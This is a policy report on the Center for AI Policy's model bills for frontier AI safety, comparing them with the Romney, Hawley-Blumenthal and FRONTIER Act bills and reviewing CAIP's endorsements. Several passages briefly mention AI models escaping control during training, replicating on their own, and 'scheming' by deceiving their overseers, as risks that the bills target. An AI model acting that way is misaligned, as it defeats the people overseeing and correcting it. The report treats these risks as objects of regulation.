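# The Center for AI Policy's Influence on US AI Legislation

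## What the Center for AI Policy was and what its model bill proposed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy organization in Washington, DC, that lobbied the US Congress from June 2023 to May 2025 for binding safety rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at the time. Its main product was a model bill, a complete draft law that legislators could adopt or borrow from. Congress enacted no such rules in those two years. It is harder to establish whether CAIP changed what Congress wrote or was willing to consider, partly because much of the evidence comes from CAIP's own staff.

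Thomas Larsen (2023), then CAIP's executive director, described it to a federal advisory committee in its first autumn as an advocacy and research group devoted to reducing catastrophic risks from future AI systems. According to a May 2025 fundraising appeal by his successor, Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP. It made its first professional hires in its first winter, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. CAIP reached its full size of ten only in January 2025 and averaged about six full-time positions over its life. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe warned in the appeal that the money would last only to the end of May. CAIP's work largely stopped then, although Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy* lists an advocacy network and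 a legislative review service as continuing.

CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby freely and back candidates but whose donors get no tax deduction. It focused on Congress because federal law can override state law and is rarely repealed, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Green-Lowe did not expect the model bill to pass in any particular year. The aim was to make strong proposals familiar to congressional staff, so that a detailed plan and working relationships would be in place when Congress decided to act. He thought Congress might act after public pressure grew slowly or, more probably, after a "warning shot", an AI incident bad enough to change what legislators will consider but not so bad that normal government breaks down. His precedents were the PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks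 and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. He thought AI safety advocates had already wasted one such opening in spring 2023, when prominent warnings alarmed Congress but the advocates had no concrete policy to offer and no lobbying network.

### From a model bill to a law

A model bill has no legal standing. A member of the House or Senate must first introduce it, whole or altered. A committee then normally takes it up, amends it and votes on it. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Most bills die in committee. A shorter route is for a congressional office to attach a few sections of the model to legislation that Congress passes every year, such as the defense authorization.

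On its *Model Legislation* page, CAIP offered to help congressional offices write a compromise version of its bill or split off one small part, and it was flexible about whether its name appeared. This was sensible lobbying, but it makes CAIP's influence hard to trace, because an office that borrowed a paragraph did not have to credit CAIP publicly.

This report distinguishes between a lobbying group's activity, its access and its outcomes. Activity is the work the group does, such as holding meetings, publishing papers and hosting events. Access means that offices consult the group, invite proposals or ask for comments on a draft. An outcome is a change in the text of a bill or in a vote. A group can hold hundreds of meetings without changing a bill, and an office can ask for advice and then ignore it. Green-Lowe's own accounting separated "outputs" from "outcomes" and listed invitations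 to submit proposals as outcomes, but under the definitions used here they are access.

### The 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) posted the text of its *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on March 11, 2024. The page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), matched the bill to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories. CAIP formally announced the bill on April 9. Its *Release* (2024) listed a new federal agency, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection among the main provisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*, the fullest independent account of how these parts fit together.

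The model bill proposed an agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator whom the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. To compete for technical staff, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay up to 150% of base pay in many posts.

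A developer's obligations depended on the level of concern the bill assigned to its system. The bill initially divided systems by the amount of computation used to train them, with the threshold at 10^24 (a trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about a month to reach the threshold.

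- Low-concern systems, below 10^24 FLOP in the final training run, carried no duties.
- Medium-concern systems, at or above that line, required the developer to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month.
- High-concern systems had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or stood at or very near the frontier. They needed permits.
- Extremely high-concern systems had no definition yet. The agency would have twelve months to write one and thirty months to set rules for deployment.

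The bill proposed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Each permit would cover only the specific machines, system or group of users that the applicant had named, so a substantial change would require a new application.

Under the bill, a company planning a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would start at medium concern. It would register who was doing the training, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they would use. If its model scored above 80% on one of the bill's listed benchmarks in the fourth month, the company would have to stop and report, because the model would now count as high-concern. For the hardware permit, it would describe how it screens customers and protects the machines against intrusion and theft. The training application would be more demanding. The company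 would have to state the most capable system it intends to build and why that system would be safe, give a theory predicting how the model's abilities will develop, and explain what it would do if the prediction failed, up to halting the run. It would also have to show how it would keep the model from escaping during training.

Three judges, drawn at random from the agency's "AI Judges" (who are human officials), score the application with help from private technical evaluators. They have sixty days to approve it, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as a cap on compute, outside audits or compulsory insurance. A company that loses can appeal to a fixed appeals board, which may consider the matter afresh, and then to the courts. Once training ends, the company still needs permission to hold the weights and to deploy the model. To deploy it, the company must provide evidence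 that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, along with plans for tracing its use and shutting it down. If the company files its four applications one after another and every panel takes the full sixty days, review alone lasts about eight months.

The bill backed these rules with criminal and civil penalties. A developer who trained a system after the agency had refused a permit, or who knowingly lied on an application, faced a felony charge and 10 to 25 years in prison. Using a frontier model without ever applying for a permit was only a misdemeanor, and Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this gave developers not to apply. The bill also imposed strict civil liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if the developer was not careless, with an exception for good-faith error. If several parties were responsible, each could owe the full amount.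 Developers could not escape liability by arguing that a system's misalignment was unforeseeable.

The model bill would create a registry to track high-performance AI chips. It would also let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, which only Congress could extend. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier AI development.

### Objections to the 2024 text

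The quickest attack on the bill came from Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it is spoken or published, and American courts treat it with great suspicion. Duffield's objection therefore assumes that training or releasing an AI model is a form of speech, which is a contested legal question. Mowshowitz responded that libertarian critics raise the same alarm at every bill, which leaves readers unable to tell the hopeless bills from the merely doubtful ones. That is a fair point about the critics, but it does not answer Duffield's legal objection.

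Matthew Mittelsteadt, another technology policy commentator, criticized the severability clause. Most large statutes have such a clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of the law in force if they strike down a part. CAIP's version opened by warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. Its middle sentence asked courts to drop an unconstitutional part only where doing so would not undermine the law's purpose. Its last sentence asked them to amend that part instead of striking it, to reduce risk as far as the Constitution permits. Mittelsteadt read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz had the same first reaction but changed his mind. He noticed that the middle sentence is weaker than a standard clause, because it lets more of the law fall when keeping the remainder would do harm. He also liked the last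 sentence, because he thought a court should be able to repair a defective provision in line with what Congress intended, but he was not sure this was legal. That doubt is serious, because federal courts generally refuse to write new text into statutes, though they often read them narrowly to save them. The clause might therefore have had little effect other than attracting criticism.

The most detailed criticism came from Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Chilson linked CAIP to the funding and fears of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. He argued at length that the proposed agency would be hard to correct. Its administrator could tighten rules freely but could not easily loosen them, which Chilson called a one-way ratchet. Fines and fees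 would fund the agency, so it would benefit from imposing them and depend less on Congress for its budget.

The bill's text largely supports him on these points. Major federal rules normally wait sixty days before taking effect so that Congress can review them, but the bill let the administrator skip the wait by finding that delay would be dangerous. If Congress rejects a rule, existing law bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. Under the bill, changing one threshold or one consequence by 20% made it a different rule. A court could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would create no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Mowshowitz, who sympathized with the bill's purpose, wanted the 20% provision removed and was uneasy about the standard for courts. He defended the waiver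 of the waiting period because Congress could still vote the rule down afterwards. He also accepted, with some discomfort, the bill's declaration that Congress meant to delegate broad powers. The declaration was meant to satisfy the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court refuses to read sweeping authority into a statute unless Congress has clearly granted it.

Chilson and Green-Lowe also disagreed about what the bill covered. Chilson wrote that it would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons. In a letter to the editor, Green-Lowe called the article deeply misleading and said the bill explicitly exempted weather models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the bill offered a fast-track form of less than two pages and listed weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars among the uses that should qualify. Developers who had to file the form would have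 faced a light burden rather than being exempt.

Green-Lowe's answer on open-source AI was weaker. Chilson had written that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe called this false, pointing out that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point concerns tracking. Mowshowitz concluded that a developer who publishes a model's weights could not meet most of the criteria for a deployment permit, because it cannot trace users, keep the model out of particular countries, prevent later modification or shut the model down. The bill required judges to weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic determinations, but he thought it amounted to a ban on releasing the weights of high-concern models. Mowshowitz favored that result and Chilson strongly opposed it, which makes their agreement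 about the bill's effect more persuasive.

Chilson said the bill's emergency powers would let the administrator, an appointed official, shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Even by Green-Lowe's account, the administrator could shut down the industry for two months without the president's approval.

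Mowshowitz's own criticisms were mostly about whether the bill would work. He thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. He worried more about the scoring, because a company could spend heavily, do well on most criteria and still not know what would get it a permit. One criterion was the applicant's reputation, and he could imagine an administration using it to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to keep newcomers out. He would have preferred more fixed requirements and fewer points. He also thought the appeals process guarded against the wrong error. Criminal courts give the accused several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst error. Under the bill, the worst error would be approving a dangerous model, but the developer could keep appealing.

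Still, he called the model bill serious and thoughtful, and argued that its opponents disliked it because it was designed to be effective. An acquaintance of his who worked on other political causes judged it "a very good v1" but had one large reservation, that an existing agency should have the task because a new one would take too long to staff and organize.

### The 2025 revision

On April 29, 2025, the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a rewritten bill, the *Responsible AI Act of 2025*. It exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow systems with limited applications. The 2024 bill measured training in FLOP instead of dollars, and its lightest duties, registration and monthly tests, would have begun at around 10^24 FLOP. If a chip like the one described earlier rents for $2 an hour, that much computation costs about $1.4 million, or roughly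 1/700 of the new threshold.

The new bill also moved the main work of judging safety out of government. A frontier developer would have independent auditors examine its system and certify that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A small office, the Frontier AI Administration, would check whether the audit was accurate and complete. It could require further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit, or refuse the permit. The new bill does not include the three-judge panels. A July 2026 bill took a similar approach. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes that bill's use of licensed private verifiers.

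Green-Lowe argued that compulsory audits would give auditors more bargaining power. Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but since no law required it, they could restrict what the evaluators saw. Evaluators often worked in a hurry, on a preview version that lacked some abilities of the product eventually sold. If a company needed an auditor's approval to launch, the auditor could insist on testing the version it planned to sell. The government office would check the audits, because otherwise a developer could look for the most accommodating auditor.

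The 2025 bill also narrowed other parts of the 2024 version. Chilson read the 2024 registry as making it a crime to transfer even one covered chip without the right form. The 2025 bill would have required reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter, and set security and customer-identification rules for the largest data centers. Private groups could sue only after suffering at least $1 billion in tangible damage, though the federal government could also sue on the public's behalf. The bill kept the emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties.

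CAIP gave a political reason for the redesign. Republicans had won the White House and both chambers of Congress in the 2024 election, and Green-Lowe described the new edition as more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. The changes address several of the earlier complaints, especially those about the bill's reach and the discretion of an agency's judges. They do not address Duffield's objection about prior restraint, because a developer above the threshold would still need the government's permission before releasing a model.

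CAIP called the new text of the bill relatively ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but also something like the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. It had considered asking for more. Green-Lowe reported that staffers gave blank stares and soon ended the meeting when they heard talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence, but listened respectfully to proposals for mandatory audits. For offices that found even audits too much, CAIP offered three "bite-sized" policies in a separate action plan.

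## The model bill compared with bills in Congress

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either edition of CAIP's model bill. The April 2024 forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes a report by the trade publication Politico Pro that the first edition had no congressional sponsors. A year later, CAIP was still offering the second edition as a template, with no sponsor or bill number. The web article *The Dawn of Regulation* therefore wrongly presents the 2024 edition as a Senate bill led by Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Gary Peters.

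Parts of the text could still have reached other bills. Four signs would point to borrowing:

- Shared wording. Two drafters seldom hit on the same unusual phrase or number separately, so this is the strongest sign a text can give.
- Shared structure. Two bills may give the same tasks to the same kinds of body. Structure spreads more easily than wording, and several groups can arrive at it independently.
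- Timing. An office can borrow only from a proposal that already exists.
- Acknowledgment. A sponsor may credit the source. Silence proves little here, because CAIP did not insist on credit.

The 2024 edition's wording is the easiest to check because Mowshowitz's *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024) quotes many of its definitions. CAIP's summaries of the 2025 edition are enough to compare provisions but not exact wording.

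Three bills in Congress are close in subject to the model bill: one that Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024, one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. In the table, "none" means the bill adds no rule of that kind.

| | CAIP 2024 | CAIP 2025 | Romney | Hawley-Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act |
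|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Duties from 10^24 FLOP, permits for high-concern systems | General-purpose developers spending $1 billion or more on training | Models above 10^26 operations | Models above 10^26 operations | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger companies |
| Who tests | Developer, then a panel of officials with private evaluators | Private auditors, checked by a federal office | Developer, using a government test | Energy Department | Developer, with licensed private auditors for the largest companies |
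| Can government block deployment? | Yes, by refusing a permit | Yes, by refusing a permit | Yes, after a review | Only if the developer refuses testing | Only by emergency order |
| Hardware rules | Chip registry, hardware permits | Chip sales reports, data-center security | Data-center reports, checks on foreign customers | None | None |
| Liability for harm | Strict | Standard of care, private suits above $1 billion in damage | None | None | None for developers, near-immunity for licensed auditors |
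| Emergency powers | Yes, up to an industry-wide halt | Yes, with compensation | None | None | Yes, against named developers and models |

### The Romney bill

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on December 19, 2024, with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. CAIP had announced the first edition of its model bill eight months earlier, so the drafters of Romney's bill could have borrowed from it. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and died when that Congress ended two weeks later. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and bills, lists it as defunct.

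Of the three bills, this one most resembles the 2024 edition of the model bill. A new office in the Commerce Department would design a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer would run the test on its own model, send in the results and give notice that it planned to deploy. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and forbid deployment if the model posed a poorly mitigated risk to national security. Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model could go to prison for up to ten years. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to check the identity of foreign customers.

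Still, this review is weaker than a permit. Under CAIP's bill, a developer could not deploy a high-concern system until a panel approved it. Under Romney's bill, the office "may" open a review, but the developer is not required to wait for one and could release the model if the office did nothing. The commerce secretary could, however, set timelines by regulation.

The bill also leaves out the danger that most worried CAIP, that a model could evade its developer's control. Its tests would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the office could not require tests for anything else. A model that could evade control would therefore pass unless it also posed one of those risks. By contrast, CAIP's criteria for a deployment permit included whether a system could survive, replicate or spread on its own.

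The wording does not match either. The bill does not mention CAIP or use its terms "low-concern", "high-concern" and "major security risk", and its compute threshold is a hundred times CAIP's lowest one. The bill's findings suggest a different origin. They cite defense and intelligence agencies and a Senate subcommittee hearing held in September 2023, six months before CAIP published its text. Hassan chaired the subcommittee, and Romney was its senior Republican.

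### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act four months after CAIP's work had largely stopped. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to begin standardized tests, some of them classified. The tests would estimate the likelihood of harms such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people overseeing it. A developer would have to take part in the tests to deploy its model, but could deploy it whatever the results.

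This bill addresses loss of control, which brings it closer to CAIP's concerns than Romney's bill. But much of the AI safety field shared those concerns. The bill has no permits, private auditors or emergency powers.

Hawley and Blumenthal had also published their own framework in September 2023, six months before CAIP posted its model bill. The framework called for an independent oversight body to license companies developing advanced models, and for those companies to be legally accountable for harm. CAIP therefore proposed licensing after the senators did, and could have borrowed the idea from them. Their 2025 bill replaced licensing with testing, so if CAIP influenced that bill, it did not do so by persuading them to support licensing.

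### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill most like the 2025 edition of CAIP's model bill, because it combines private audits with federal emergency powers. It began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment in June 2026. They introduced the much narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members from each party.

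The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as developers grow. They all must publish a report with each new model and disclose critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor that the government licenses. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough, and reports at least every six months.

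If an IVO finds that a company's defenses against theft of its model are weak, it sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on that plan. Within 30 days of the original report, the company must send the department a full response and publish a redacted copy of the report. It can keep selling the model throughout, and can release new ones. The company must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill itself does not require it to carry them out. The department could, however, write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

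Under CAIP's 2025 edition, the government could have refused the company a deployment permit until it fixed the problem. The main difference between the two bills is that a developer needs official approval to release a model under CAIP's bill, but can release one under the FRONTIER Act unless officials intervene. CAIP's bill would also require the developer to show that its safeguards were adequate, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to justify an order to stop a model.

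Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer in the $1 billion group may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This registration requirement looks a little like a permit, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the department no power to reject a statement on the grounds that a model is unsafe.

The two bills also differ in what auditors would judge. Under CAIP's bill, auditors would certify the safeguards on the system itself. An IVO would examine the company's framework, governance and risk controls, and could find them acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

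The FRONTIER Act addresses Green-Lowe's complaint that developers could restrict what evaluators saw. It would give IVOs a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, with fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that refuse. The department could also order a second assessment to check the first, and revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence. These powers would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient IVO, but IVOs would still lack a veto.

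Both bills include a $1 billion spending test. CAIP counted only spending on training, while the FRONTIER Act counts three years of all AI development costs and adds a revenue test. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a company could avoid the licensed audit by spending well over $10 billion before it earned much revenue. CAIP's spending test would not have had that gap. The equivalent threshold in the June draft was $500 million in revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The $1 billion spending test was apparently added only in July 2026, more than a year after CAIP's edition, and such a round number does not suggest copying.

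The emergency powers in CAIP's 2024 edition could have covered the whole industry, while the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict particular models from a particular developer, including models it uses only internally. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the secretary can issue it without advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The developer can ask the department for a hearing, but until the order becomes final, courts can hear only constitutional claims. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day.

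The FRONTIER Act omits other parts of CAIP's program entirely. It has no rules for chips or data centers and no new liability for developers, and it protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. The June draft protected whistleblowers, as CAIP's 2024 edition had, but the July bill does not.

No sponsor has credited CAIP. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Scott Peters thanks "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the draft but names none of them.

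The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September, and the bill appears to have still been in committee in early December 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

### Other possible sources

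The FRONTIER Act's wording most closely matches that of state laws. It repeats almost word for word California's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The definition refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" and covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

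The federal definition of a frontier model likewise follows the New York text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That wording may have come from California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (October 2025) noted that both states used the same compute threshold, but California's law also counted computation from later fine-tuning. New York then amended its law to align some key definitions with California's, as Pozza, Scott and White describe in an article from the law firm Wiley.

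The sponsors also switched from California's deadline for reporting a safety incident to New York's. The June draft gave developers 15 days, as California does, and the July bill gives them 72 hours, as New York does. The Office of Rep. Trahan names both states' laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as closely related statutes that the federal bill would partly displace. The evidence for the influence of the California and New York laws therefore includes shared wording, shared structure, the right timing and a form of acknowledgment, while the evidence for CAIP's influence is limited to the timing and part of the structure.

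The idea of licensed auditors draws less on state laws, but it also predates CAIP's version. King traces it to April 2023, two months before CAIP began, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets". Government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them.

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it. SB 813, a California bill from February 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. Its grounds for revoking a license, such as loss of independence from the industry or obsolete methods, closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, published a similar plan on April 15, 2025, two weeks before CAIP released its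 second edition. In his version, certification would be voluntary, and certified companies would gain some protection from lawsuits. *LawAI Research Notes II* also lists 2025 bills in Michigan and Illinois that called for third-party audits or reviews.

CAIP differed from Ball and SB 813 by making the audit a condition of deployment. The FRONTIER Act requires the licensed audit for the largest developers, as CAIP wanted, but does not make it a condition of deployment. It also protects the auditors from lawsuits, whereas Ball would have protected the developers. The bill's licensing rules are closest to SB 813's, but the bill does not closely follow either CAIP's plan or Ball's.

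Gladstone AI's action plan makes the influence of the 2024 edition harder to trace. The plan came out in March 2024, on the day CAIP posted its text, and it also proposed a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license developers. A congressional office that took up licensing or emergency powers after that date could have found the ideas in either document, or heard about them from someone who had read both.

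The emergency orders may have a more recent source, a framework published by Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the framework as letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests. The summary of the June 2026 draft lists no emergency orders, so the sponsors seem to have added them within about a month. Anthropic's framework was already public by then, and CAIP had closed more than a year earlier.

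The sponsors may also have wanted to restrain a power that officials were already using. In August 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), described the Trump administration as regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. CAIP, by contrast, proposed emergency powers because it thought the government had too little authority to step in.

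With so many possible sources, resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance that Obernolte's and Trahan's staff had taken the idea of private audits from CAIP. Their bill might have been 90% likely to include such audits if they had, and 80% likely if they hadn't, because many others had proposed them. On those numbers, seeing private audits in the bill raises the chance of borrowing only from 10% to 11%.

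A peculiar detail shared with a bill would be much stronger evidence of influence. The 2024 edition had several such details, including the "AI Judges" and the 20% rule for reissuing rejected regulations, but none appears in the three bills. That makes wholesale copying of the 2024 edition very unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller effects. A lobbyist can persuade a congressional office to take an interest in the subject, change a threshold or drop a clause without leaving a recognizable phrase in the bill. Only records and testimony from the people involved could reveal that kind of influence.

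## Edits, endorsements, meetings and press coverage

CAIP's endorsements of bills are the easiest part of its record to check, because congressional offices and committees often published them. CAIP's website lists seven bills whose sponsors published its endorsement. Green-Lowe counted fewer in his May 2025 appeal. He wrote that CAIP had endorsed about a dozen bills, and that three of the sponsoring offices had named it in their press releases and printed its full quote.

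The two figures probably count different things, since a sponsor can also publish an endorsement through a committee's website. Three of the seven bills come from the House Science Committee's pages. *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists CAIP as one of eleven endorsers of a bill to set up a federal center for evaluating AI systems. *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act* lists it as one of twelve endorsers, and *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists it as one of five for a bill to give researchers computing power.

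Green-Lowe was still expecting a whistleblower bill when he wrote, so his count leaves out a fourth bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (Lee, 2025) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025. Senator Coons's office (2025) named CAIP among the bill's six endorsers.

That leaves three bills: one on screening orders for synthetic DNA, one on outside checks of AI systems (the VET AI Act) and one on AI security incidents (the Secure AI Act). Their sponsors' offices may be the three Green-Lowe meant, but he did not name them. Another candidate is the office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat. She sponsored the workforce bill, and the House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2024) prints CAIP's quote in full.

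CAIP's endorsement probably added little to most of these bills. OpenAI and Google endorsed all three bills on the Science Committee's pages, and Anthropic endorsed the one on the evaluation center. Green-Lowe wrote that such bills already had broad support, that other groups were better placed to advance them, and that CAIP had little influence over when they passed. Its endorsement could have mattered more for bills with few other endorsers. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9466, the AI Development Practices Act* (2024) lists only two, CAIP and a technology trade group. CAIP's own list of seven bills omits it.

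Representatives Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick introduced the DNA bill, *H.R. 9194*, in July 2024. It would have had a federal standards agency develop voluntary standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, to keep terrorists from simply buying the material for a weapon that AI had helped them design. Green-Lowe made a stronger claim about this bill, writing that CAIP was the only organization listed as an endorser, and called the absence of others "pretty insane".

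Green-Lowe is the only source for the claim that the Center was the sole endorser of H.R. 9194. A week after the Science Committee approved the bill, the App Association (2024), a trade group, wrote to the committee to applaud its work on AI. The letter's subject line listed H.R. 9194 and eight other bills. The letter does not refute Green-Lowe, because general praise for a batch of bills is weaker than an endorsement of one of them.

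Even if he was right, other groups also cared about the problem. *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from Congresswoman Brownley's office, lists thirteen organizations that backed a letter asking the White House for strong guidance on DNA screening. They include CAIP, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience.

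### What became of the endorsed bills

The Science Committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote on September 11, 2024. In *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), CAIP strongly endorsed the DNA and evaluation-center bills and welcomed four of the others. None of the bills imposed the binding regulation CAIP wanted. Chairman Frank Lucas praised the package for avoiding "burdensome or unnecessary regulations" in the committee's announcement, *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. The VET AI Act had cleared a Senate committee six weeks earlier, according to *Hickenlooper AI Bill & Six Other Hick Bills Pass Senate Committee* (2024), from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

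CAIP then tried to get several of the bills to a final vote. On November 21, eleven groups wrote to the leaders of both chambers, urging them to finish work on AI bills that committees had already approved. CAIP is listed first among the signatories of SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024), which fits Green-Lowe's statement that CAIP organized an open letter for such bills. The groups warned of "misaligned autonomous AI agents" as well as fraud, hacking and bioweapons. The other signatories included a software industry association and a Catholic social justice lobby, so CAIP could at least get its main concern into a letter that very different groups would sign.

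The letter did not get the bills passed. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024) records the DNA bill as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended. Kraus's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's last newsletter, lists eight bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. It also lists AI-related laws that Congress did pass in those years, such as the Take It Down Act against nonconsensual intimate images. None of those laws is among the seven bills on CAIP's website.

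Several of the bills have since been reintroduced, and the DNA bill has advanced furthest. A one-page summary from the House Science Committee lists Representative Andrea Salinas as its new sponsor and McCormick again as co-sponsor. The new version dates from April 2025, and BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate on July 21, 2026. When the House passed it, the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* stressed that its standards would be voluntary and impose no new federal mandates.

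In June 2026 the committee approved another package of AI bills, including new versions of the workforce bill and the CREATE AI Act (*Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*). The committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29 to 0, according to MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*.

The package also contained the AI Security and Innovation Act, which looks like a successor to the 2024 bill for an evaluation center. The two bills' official long titles are nearly the same, but the newer one, as listed in FastDemocracy's *HR 9363* (2026), omits the phrase "robustness, resilience, and safety". This moves the bill's stated purpose away from what CAIP liked best about the earlier bill, which was that it gave the center a dedicated mission to measure AI safety. The shorter title does not prove that the center would neglect safety, and the summary in the House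 Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* still mentions identifying and mitigating AI risks.

Other bills have moved less:

- Senator John Hickenlooper reintroduced the VET AI Act on July 31, 2025, and congress.wiki's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) shows it going to the Senate Commerce Committee.
- The whistleblower bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support.
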